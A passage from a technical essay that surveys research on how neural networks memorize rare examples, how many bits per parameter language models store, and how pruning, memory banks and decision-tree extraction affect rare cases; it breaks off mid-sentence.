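About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Networks trained without them lost about 3.4 percentage points of test accuracy, compared with 2.6 points for networks trained without an equal number of randomly chosen images. So the memorized images contributed more to accuracy than random ones, but by less than a point. Zhang reported the same pattern for CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, removing some of the memorized examples helped slightly.

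A second experiment supports the theory more strongly. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that each raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. Most of the affected test images depended this strongly on only one training image.

| Dataset | Test images that depended on a memorized image | Share of test set | Depended on only one |
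|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

In CIFAR-100, these pairs contained 964 training images, just under 2% of the training set. Removing them lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, which Feldman and Zhang found comparable to the effect of removing 11,000 random images. Nearly all of the loss fell on the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. The 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy obscures this much larger drop on a small group of inputs, as people who worry about edge cases would expect.

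Some of this dependence is an artifact of how people collected the images. When the influence exceeded 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or shots from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were separate pictures that looked very similar.

The effect also appears in networks that learn from images without labels. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that removing the most memorized images from such a network's training data hurt performance on later tasks more than removing random ones did, even when the task was to estimate depth in a scene.

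### Text that language models recite

These results may not carry over to language models. A classifier gives each image one label, whereas a language model predicts a passage piece by piece and can memorize some of it while inferring the rest. Training thousands of large language models on random subsets would also cost far too much. Researchers therefore often count a passage as memorized if the model continues it word for word when given the beginning.

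Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) used this definition in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, with 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the prompt and the next 50 as the test. They predicted which passages a model would memorize during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data), removed the 1%, 5% or 10% most at risk, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Memorization fell substantially, and the model lost almost none of its usefulness.

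The memorization here differs from that in the image experiments, so the two results need not conflict. Borkar and colleagues attribute much of the recitation of emails and chats to duplicated or templated text, which is not rare. The models had also learned most of what they knew before fine-tuning began. The small loss in performance from removing recited passages is therefore weak evidence against the argument from rare cases.

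Whether a model memorizes frequent or rare strings first can depend on the definition of memorization. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ghosh, Das and colleagues trained language models on artificial languages with known grammars. When they counted a string as memorized once the model predicted it well, the models memorized frequent strings first. Under a stricter definition, a model has memorized a string only if it predicts the string better than it ever could by learning from the other strings. By that definition, the models memorized rare strings first, because those strings shared fewer grammatical rules with the rest of the data.

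Under the stricter definition, the models still memorized some strings before they had learned the language as well as they could. But when Ghosh and colleagues trained a model less on strings it had already learned, it memorized less and learned the language better. So some memorization was unavoidable, but ordinary training produced more than learning the language required.

### Cutting the weights that few inputs use

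Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited the trained network rather than its training data. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the network's prediction error bends as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, the loss curves very sharply in some directions, because a small change to the weights stops the network from reciting it. But different passages depend on different directions, so when the loss is averaged over many texts, it is nearly flat in directions that matter for only a few of them and curved in directions that matter for many.

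The team ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. For selected matrices of weights, they recorded the signals going in and the gradients coming back, which indicate how the loss would respond to a change in the output. They then split each matrix into components, each of which pairs one pattern of input signals with one pattern of gradients. The estimated curvature of a component is

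λ × μ,

where μ is the average strength of the input pattern and λ that of the gradient pattern. In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the most curved components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the others to zero.

Before the edit, the model recited nearly all of a set of passages from its training data and nearly all of a set of historical quotations. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of the passages and 16.1% of the quotations. The edit also made the model worse at predicting text in general, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. The damage to its other abilities varied widely.

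| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Math that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on the rarest facts. It changed by a few points at most on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on the chief executives of companies. The ranking by frequency was approximate, but this result is some of the best evidence from language models that rare knowledge depends on weights that little else uses.

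In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The results for logic look better, though the paper's example of an improvement is unconvincing. The edited model misread the order of operations in a true-or-false expression and misjudged one part of it. It still got the right answer because, under its reading, the whole expression was false whether that part was true or false.

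Merullo and colleagues also edited an image classifier that they had trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The share of those labels it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The memorized labels were useless by design, so losing them could only help. The language model had also memorized useful information, and it performed worse without it.

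### Giving memorized text its own neurons

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that ordinary training does not neatly separate the neurons that store memorized text from the neurons a model uses for other text, so removing memorized text can damage the model. They trained a language model on 20,000 short stories plus another 100 that they repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then searched for the neurons responsible for the memorized material and switched them off. Removing the random strings did little damage with the better of two search methods, but removing the natural stories made the model worse at predicting new ones.

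Other experiments suggest that networks do not store each memorized example separately. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on two-step reasoning problems, some with wrong answers. Erasing the first step's result from a model's internal activity also made it worse at reproducing the wrong answers it had memorized. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained image classifiers on random labels and found that the number of times a network had to see each example to memorize it could fall as the dataset grew, which would be surprising if the network stored each example independently.

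Ghosal and colleagues first tried to keep what the model learned from the repeated stories separate. They let those stories change only one group of neurons and let all other text change only the rest. The model learned more slowly, and it still got worse when they removed the first group, because the remaining neurons had come to depend on that group.

Their second method worked better. About 70% of the neurons in the relevant layers learned from every text. The others formed a pool, and each text always activated the same subset of it. Training on other texts keeps overwriting what the shared neurons retain about any one text. The pool neurons are active less often, so they retain more. After training, the researchers removed the whole pool. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, without making the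 model worse at new ones. An earlier paper on image classifiers, *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, used a similar technique to cut accuracy on memorized examples from 100% to 3%.

This gives some hope of explaining a general part of a model while keeping its exceptions elsewhere, which is also the aim of designs with separate memory banks. But the memorized stories were repeated many times in training, so the result does not establish that the method could isolate facts that appear only once. The method also depends on recognizing repeated texts. It still worked when 10% of the labels identifying them were wrong, but much less well when half were. The shared neurons that remain are also no easier to interpret than before.

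### Rare parts in new combinations

On CIFAR-100, memorizing an image helped almost only on a few similar test images. A memorized example can be more widely useful if the learner can extract a reusable part from it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* proves this for linear models, in which each feature of an input adds a fixed amount to the answer. Most training examples contain at most one rare feature. The learner can work out from many examples how much the common features add, so the rest of the answer must come from the rare one.

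Suppose the task is to add the values of three pictures. One training example has a 3, a 4 and an unfamiliar symbol, and the total is 12. A learner that already knows the digits and fits this example exactly has learned that the symbol is worth 5, and can use that value in any other sum. According to the theorem, the expected squared error on inputs that combine t such once-seen features is at most about σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training answers. So when there is little noise, the learner can handle combinations that were not in its training data.

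In the experiments, neural networks learned a similar task, adding three pictured digits. The training data also included ten unfamiliar characters, once each, with values from 0 to 9. Each test sum contained two of these characters. Networks that fitted their training data closely had an average loss of 0.14 to 0.18 on these sums. When a strong penalty on large weights kept the networks from fitting the data as closely, the loss rose to between 0.64 and 2.87.

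The network's design mattered even more. A network that mixed the three pictures from its first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty. The successful networks processed each picture separately and then combined the results, which suits addition. The test also reused the ten character images from training, so only the combinations were new.

Language models can also learn to apply what they first memorized by rote. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had eight models memorize pairs of subjects and facts linked by a meaningless token. After fine-tuning on a few prompts that expressed the relation in ordinary words, the models could use the memorized pairs to answer meaningful prompts.

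Memorization does not always help with rare cases, though. *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, by Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, describes networks that reach zero training error by memorizing examples and therefore fail to learn the true pattern. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) found that language models relied more on memorized patterns for unusual inputs in three of four tasks, and that this reliance often caused errors. Some failures on edge cases thus occur because the model applies a common pattern where it does not belong. A short explanation could describe such a pattern and might help people predict the failures.

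### Whether the lost information had a shorter form

The argument from rare cases works only if memorized information is useful and no short rule can replace it. Removal experiments measure lost accuracy, which is a poor measure of how many bits the lost information would take to write down.

Arithmetic is the clearest example. Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged it more than factual recall, even though arithmetic has a short description, a procedure that children learn at school and that covers every sum. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized individual sums or had a precise method of calculation in weights that few other tasks use. The same edit also damaged recall of chief executives' names, which do not follow from any rule, so the damage alone cannot distinguish arbitrary facts from regular ones.

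A network that learns only from labeled photos needs a photo of a white peacock, but a person can cover all of them by writing that some peacocks are white. Feldman and Zhang's experiments don't show how many of the 964 influential CIFAR-100 images a person could replace with sentences like that one.

How much a learner has to memorize also depends on what it already knows. Ghosh and colleagues compare an English speaker and a German speaker memorizing a German paragraph. The German speaker can predict many of the words from the grammar and meaning, so they have less to memorize. Similarly, a classifier trained from scratch on 50,000 small images may have to memorize some as exceptions that a network with more experience would recognize anyway.

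Even if we know how many exceptions there are, we can't tell how much space they need. Feldman and Zhang found 18,099 CIFAR-100 images with memorization scores above 0.25. Naming one of 100 classes takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so their labels would fit in about 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. But to use this list to label a new picture, a model must also match the picture to a similar listed image, and that ability may take far more space than the list.

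Feldman and Zhang also tested whether the network stores its exceptions in its last layer, which turns an internal representation of the image into a label. They took a network trained on all the images, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer thousands of times on random subsets of the images. Only 38 images had scores above 0.25. The earlier layers had already learned to represent the memorized images much like others of the same class, so the last layer could label them without being trained on them. To read out the exceptions as a list, one would have to separate them from the features the network uses for all its other images.

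## Measurements of what models store and what they lose when compressed

Researchers train networks on data whose information content they know exactly, then calculate how much of that information the networks retain. This gives a count in bits, which removal experiments do not provide.

### Bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings of 64 tokens. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. The strings share no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them.

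If a model gives a token probability p, an encoder that uses the model's predictions needs log₂(1/p) bits to write that token down. The amount of information the model holds about N strings is therefore

704 × N − Σ log₂(1/p),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the strings. If training brings the cost of a string down from 704 bits to 104, the model holds 600 bits of it.

As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, this total rose and then leveled off at a maximum, which they took as the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters (weights) reached about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Capacity was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter across models of up to 20 million parameters. This is a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits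 per parameter, so most of the extra bits went unused.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier found that models store about 2 bits per parameter, using made-up biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. There were 200 possible birth cities, so specifying one takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. All the facts together take about 48 bits per person, with the city of work adding nothing because it follows from the employer. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store between three and four million such people, including their names. The models could also use these facts to answer questions, so they had learned more than the wording of the biographies.

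A model stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, it stored 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training text junk, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, compared with 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss for the rarer facts to a factor of 2. A model may therefore fail to learn a rare fact even if it has plenty of room to store it.

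Later estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies Morris and colleagues' approach to small transformers that had to learn random labels. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) uses sequences with no statistical structure.

| Source | What the models had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5–3.8 |
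| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies seen 100 times | 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |
| *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* | Sequences without structure | 0.5–1 |

In all of these experiments, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of bits per parameter depended on the data and the training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) disputes even the proportionality. It argues that earlier researchers trained their models too little and tuned them too narrowly, and that a transformer's width has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But a million arbitrary facts of 10 bits each take 10 million bits however a model stores them. If the width grows that slowly, the bits have to be stored elsewhere, such as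 in a larger table of word representations or in more precise weights.

These figures improve Hendrycks and Hiscott's size comparison. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. If results from small models also hold at that size, each parameter could store about 2 bits of arbitrary facts, or about 250 gigabytes in total. The file is perhaps eight times larger than the facts it can store. An eightfold reduction would matter a lot to an engineer, but 250 gigabytes is still far too much to fit into a paragraph.

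Capacity is only the most a model can hold, and a model trained on ordinary text may use much of it for things that have a shorter description. To measure memorization of text, Morris and colleagues counted only the bits a model saved in encoding the text beyond those a reference model trained on much more text could save. Models memorized small datasets almost entirely. Once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, this kind of memorization declined and the model began to predict new text better. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store each text separately has to find what the texts share.

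Today's language models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't be a list of its training data. It could still consist largely of lists. The reference model has also learned that Paris is the capital of France, so this measure counts that and any other widely repeated fact as generalization, even if no rule produces it.

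### Questions that only stored facts can answer

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to isolate the knowledge that a model can only store as a list. Li, who is chief scientist of Pine AI and not the Li of the biography experiments, compiled 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out from other facts. Some ask when a particular museum or university was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's specialty, along with a related paper, system, institution or co-author. Founding years are partly predictable, since most institutions date from the last few centuries, but specifying one year out of about 500 still takes about 9 bits.

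Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six landmark models. The smallest has half a billion parameters, and the largest is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is not public. A question belongs to the tier of the first landmark that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier contains questions that none could answer.

Li then tested 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variance in accuracy between models. Some of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For them, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token, which suggests that the facts are spread over the whole model.

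To find out whether newer models know more facts for their size, Li fitted the equation

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × (release date in months)

to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The estimate of c was 0.13 percentage points per month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Li contrasts this with the "densing law", a proposed trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. If that held for obscure facts, c would be about 1.3.

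Li made the same calculation for four well-known tests, using scores that the developers had published.

| Test | Models | Change in score per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 100 | +0.13 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | +0.82 points |
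| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | +1.99 points |

At a fixed size, models have become much better at science questions that require reasoning, while their recall of obscure facts has barely changed. This contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because developers compete on the well-known tests and questions from them can leak into training data. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, so some of the gain on GPQA Diamond may come from extra computation instead of better use of the weights. In Li's comparison of 30 models with and without such reasoning, the reasoning improved recall of obscure facts by only 2.3 points on average, and not at all in the most obscure tier.

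A finding of "no measurable gain" is also compatible with a modest gain. Li's best estimate implies that a model could match the previous year's recall with about a fifth fewer parameters. At the upper end of the confidence interval, it could do so with nearly half as many. The densing law would imply a reduction of more than 90% in a year, which Li's data rule out.

*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), by two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC, reanalyzes the first version of Li's work, which covered 89 models. They report that 131 of the 1,400 questions, including a quarter of those about researchers, were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that Li's code didn't score models the way Li's paper described. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, and they didn't trust the lower figure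 either. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

The flat trend over time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC recalculated it with separate adjustments for each developer and model family, without the open landmark models, and under both scoring methods. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points per month of zero. However, they pointed out that Li had refuted a claim the densing law's proponents had not made, since the law was never meant to cover factual recall.

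### How much of the result Li built in

Li excluded every question whose answer a model could derive, so we would expect better reasoning not to help much, and the result can't show that most of what a model knows is underivable. Li's selection also accounts for part of the link between accuracy and size, because it dropped about 15% of candidate questions that a smaller landmark model had answered and a larger one hadn't. On SimpleQA, which Li did not design, size still accounted for 90% of the variation in accuracy, though with only ten models.

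The choice of questions does not explain the lack of improvement over time. Facts that no one can derive still have to be stored, but models could have become better at storing them. Allen-Zhu and Li doubled the number of bits stored per parameter just by showing the model each fact more often. Li's own account also gives a reason to expect progress. It divides a model's parameters among facts, skills and language, so if newer models need fewer parameters for skills, they should have more left for facts. Either developers did not use the freed space for obscure facts, or the models did not see those facts often enough to learn them.

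Refusals could also have hidden some progress. In the revised version, a refusal counts the same as not knowing the answer, and some newer models refuse far more often. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the first version of the test penalized wrong answers more than refusals, and scores on it showed no improvement either.

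How often a fact appears in training text matters, as does a model's size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links factual recall to both model size and how frequent a topic is. In a subset of 78 of Li's questions, an entity's Wikipedia page views correlated with how many models answered correctly (r = 0.77). A fact about something famous can still be rare. For the most widely covered entities, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time, since most texts that mention a famous bridge don't include the year it opened.

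Li's results are good evidence that part of a model is a long list of facts that better training methods have not shortened much. We can't tell from them how large that part is, because nobody has measured how many parameters store facts. The list is long only because it has many simple, separate entries, and few of them have anything to do with whether a model is safe. Reasoning per parameter has improved rapidly, however, which suggests that older models used more parameters for their skills than necessary.

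### Removing nine-tenths of the weights

If much of a network's size serves rare cases, making the network smaller should hurt those cases first. Hooker, Courville and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They also took unpruned networks and rounded their weights to 16 or 8 bits.

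They measured uneven damage in two ways. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. They also counted the images for which the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 originals.

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images with a new most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
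| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by only four percentage points, so most of the weights contributed little to the average result. But the loss was very uneven across classes. Some of the 637 affected classes did better relative to the average, but the losses were larger than the gains. The pruned networks' most common answer also differed from the original networks' on about 10% of the test images, so their fidelity to the originals was roughly 90%.

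The smaller numbers in the table are less meaningful. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as affected if its change was significant at the 5% level, which would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. Rounding to 16 bits affected 58 classes and removing 30% of the weights affected 68, barely more than expected by chance. Rounding to 16 bits left accuracy almost unchanged but still changed the most common answer for about 2,000 images. Those images were probably close calls, where almost any disturbance would change the answer. The same may be true of many of the 5,136 images affected by heavy pruning.

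Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images, about half of them affected by pruning. They judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong label or too little information to identify the right one, compared with 9% of the others. They saw several objects, so that more than one label could be reasonable, in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the others. Unpruned networks classified only about 40% of the affected images correctly. Part of what pruning removes is therefore noise, and an explanation of the network's abilities can leave it out without loss.

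Another part of what the networks lose is real knowledge. In 44% of the affected images, the network had to tell apart very similar categories, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, compared with 9% of the other images. The pruned networks also did worse on blurred or otherwise corrupted photos and on unusual natural images. The four-point drop in accuracy alone doesn't show any of this, or any change in safety-relevant behavior.

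### Rare diseases in pruned networks

An image can be hard without being rare, so the ImageNet results leave open whether pruning hurts rare cases in particular. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with medical images, whose categories differ greatly in frequency. The chest X-ray dataset had 44,625 training images without any finding, but only 88 of the rarest condition, air in the space between the lungs. The second dataset had eight kinds of skin lesion, with between 203 and 10,944 training images of each.

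Khalid and colleagues pruned up to 95% of the weights in two kinds of network, using four methods. One removes the smallest weights, two use gradients to estimate which weights matter, and the last chooses weights at random. With every method, rarer conditions generally lost accuracy earlier and lost more of it. The researchers suggest that a network develops many overlapping ways to recognize a condition it sees often, but depends on a few weights for a rare one. This would also explain why the pattern appears even with random pruning.

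SNIP, one of the gradient-based methods, preserved accuracy best. The comparison between methods is not entirely fair, because Khalid and colleagues trained the networks further after gradient-based pruning but not after the other two methods. The results for individual rare conditions are also uncertain, since one condition had only 55 test images. The overall relationship with frequency is more convincing because it appeared in both datasets and both kinds of network.

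They also examined heat maps that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's answer. Pruning changed these maps more with some methods than with others, but the change did not differ consistently between common and rare conditions. With gradient-based pruning, the highlighted areas still mattered to the network's answer even after accuracy had begun to fall. This is slight evidence against the idea that explanations break down first on rare cases, though each heat map explains only one answer, not the whole model.

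Evidence from pruning supports the claim that a shorter version of a model loses rare cases first. But pruning is a crude way to shorten a model. The standard methods do nothing to protect rare classes, and the smaller network they produce is just as unreadable as the original. Someone writing an explanation, by contrast, can choose which rare cases to keep.

### Measuring how compressible a network is

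*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends the minimum description length principle to neural networks, giving the link between compression and description length a stronger theoretical basis. Older versions of the theory assume that any change to a model's parameters changes its predictions. This assumption fails for neural networks because many different settings of the weights can produce exactly the same predictions.

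Consider a model with two weights. If both matter independently, someone who describes the model has to state both fairly precisely. If the predictions depend only on the sum of the weights, one number is enough. Urdshals and colleagues measure this with the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes how fast the set of acceptable weight settings shrinks as the tolerated increase in loss, ε, gets smaller. The number of bits needed to specify a good enough model is approximately

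λ × log₂(1/ε).

A tolerance of 1/1,024 requires about 10 bits when both weights matter (λ = 1) and 5 bits when only their sum matters (λ = ½). For a network with d weights, λ is at most d/2 and can be much smaller. Dividing the formula by d gives the number of bits needed per weight, so a network with a higher λ should tolerate less rounding.

They checked this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many points in training, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of distinct values each weight needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). As training went on, the models became more complex, as measured by λ, and harder to compress.

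Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. The estimates depend on several settings that researchers choose, and Urdshals and colleagues expect their estimates to differ from the true values. These estimates agree with a separate measurement based on rounding, which is reassuring but mainly supports comparisons between models.

A rise in loss of 0.5 is also a large tolerance. If loss is measured in nats, as is usual, this rise multiplies a model's perplexity by about 1.65, whereas Merullo and colleagues' edit, which badly damaged recall of rare facts, multiplied it by only 1.2. Other tolerances gave similar results, but any limit on average loss allows compression to remove rare abilities as long as the common ones remain. Like epiplexity, λ does not distinguish a complicated procedure from a long list.

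A model whose content is a list can lose much of it when its weights are rounded. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models, rounding the weights to 8 bits lost nothing, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

### A separate store for rare facts

Because models lose rare facts easily, engineers have tried storing them separately from the rest of the model. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Apple that combines a small language model, called the anchor, with a large bank of additional weights. The anchor processes every text. The bank is divided into blocks by topic, and the model loads only the few blocks that fit the text.

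To define the topics, the Apple researchers sorted 3.2 billion training documents into 16 clusters of similar texts. They split each cluster into 16 smaller ones and repeated this until they had four levels, with 65,536 clusters at the lowest. A cluster can have its own block of weights. A separate small model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system uses these numbers to pick the closest of the 16 top-level clusters, then the closest of the 16 clusters inside it, and so on down. A question about a chemical element might lead to a broad science cluster and then a narrower chemistry one. The system loads the block for each cluster along this path and adds the blocks as extra neurons in the anchor's feed-forward layers, where transformers are thought to keep most of their facts.

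The same sorting applies during training. Training on any document changes the anchor's weights, but a block changes only when the document comes from its cluster. A block for a narrow topic therefore changes rarely, and unrelated texts do not overwrite what it has learned. Ghosal and colleagues relied on the same effect, but they discarded the separate neurons after training.

In one test, models had to give the atomic numbers of the elements. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got only 17% right for the roughly 24 elements that appeared least often in its training data. With a bank of 21 billion parameters, from which it loaded about 150 million at a time, it got 83% of them right.

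The model with the bank had also trained for longer, which could account for some of the difference. Pouransari and colleagues checked this on a smaller model with 410 million parameters. Doubling its training without adding a bank raised its score on questions that need specific knowledge from 40.9% to only 41.1%, while adding the bank raised it to 45.9%. They also trained a generic block, the same size as the blocks a model loads, to use for every question. On specific knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 51.3% with the generic block and 54.9% with blocks chosen by topic. On common knowledge, the choice of block made almost no difference (64.4% and 64.5%). The blocks therefore seem to hold mostly specific facts, as intended.

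The ordinary model had enough capacity to store the rare elements it got wrong. Given the names of all 118 elements, a table of their atomic numbers takes less than 650 bits, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters can store billions of bits. Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary open model with fewer parameters, got 96.6% right without a bank. So when a model gets a rare case wrong, the cause may be how it was trained, and a larger model is not the only remedy.

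Separate storage also lets people find and remove knowledge by topic. When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. To learn what a model relies on for chemistry, someone could start with the blocks it loads for chemistry questions. Such knowledge is much harder to locate in an ordinary network.

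The design draws a boundary between common and specific knowledge, which an explanation could use to mark the cases it does not cover. The design does not make the whole model shorter. In the largest version, the bank has about 15 times as many parameters as the anchor, and nobody can yet read the anchor's 1.4 billion weights or the weights in the blocks.

The researchers compared their memory bank, which stores facts in weights, with a store of text that people can read. Letting the 1.4-billion-parameter model look up Wikipedia passages before answering raised its score on specific knowledge from 46.9% to 49.2%, while the memory bank raised it to 52.4%. The two approaches can be combined, and the 410-million-parameter model scored 45.7% with both, 44.5% with the bank alone and 41.6% with Wikipedia alone. In these tests, the models scored about three points lower with the rare facts in readable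 text than with them in weights, though the lookup system was basic.

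## Rules and decision trees extracted from trained networks

Rule extraction, unlike pruning, replaces all of a network's weights with rules. These rules often form a decision tree, in which each answer to a question about the input leads either to another question or to a leaf that gives the final answer. Researchers can count a tree's nodes (its questions and leaves) and measure its fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network, to see how much each extra question increases agreement.

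### Growing a tree on a model's answers

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a method for extracting a decision tree from any model that can be run. The method first fits a probability distribution to the training inputs so that it can generate similar new ones. The tree starts as a single leaf with the model's most common answer. To split a leaf, the method generates inputs that would reach it, runs the model on them, and looks for the feature and threshold that best separate the model's different answers. It splits the leaf that offers the largest gain and repeats until the tree reaches a chosen size. The researchers then compare the tree with the model on held-out inputs.

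The gain depends on how mixed the answers are. For a group of inputs C, the method computes the impurity

H(C) = P(C) × (1 − Σ p_y²),

where P(C) is the share of all inputs that fall in the group and p_y is the share of the group for which the model's answer is y. The gain from a split is the impurity of the group minus the impurities of its two parts.

Suppose a model answers yes to half of all inputs, which gives an impurity of 0.5. If a question divides the inputs into two equal parts, one with 90% yes answers and one with 10%, each part contributes 0.09 to the remaining impurity, so the gain is 0.32. If a group contains only one input in a thousand, again with half of the answers yes, a question that separates its answers perfectly gains only 0.0005. The method will not reach this group until it has used up the larger gains, and the size limit may stop it first. Small trees therefore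 leave out rare cases even when those cases follow a clear rule.

Bastani and colleagues' trees agreed with the original models more closely than trees from CART, a standard algorithm that does not generate new inputs. The first three rows below give F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Original model | Fidelity of extracted tree | Fidelity of CART tree |
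|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Driving a simulated car up a hill | Control policy | 81.3% | 78.6% |

These problems were small, with at most 569 patients. The car task has only two input features, but the tree still disagreed with the policy on nearly a fifth of the test inputs.

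A short tree can still reveal a dangerous exception. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicted diabetes risk. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest rated people as low-risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently, and that the doctor might already have acted on their diabetes risk. If a hospital used the forest to decide who needed preventive care, it could withdraw care from the people it was helping. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features, so a ranking of features would not have revealed the problem. But the forest was a poor predictor, with an F1 score of only 0.24.

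### Trees that look at the whole input

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, thought it wise to give up trying to understand a network's decisions through its individual hidden units. They trained trees in which every question takes in the whole input. At each node, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

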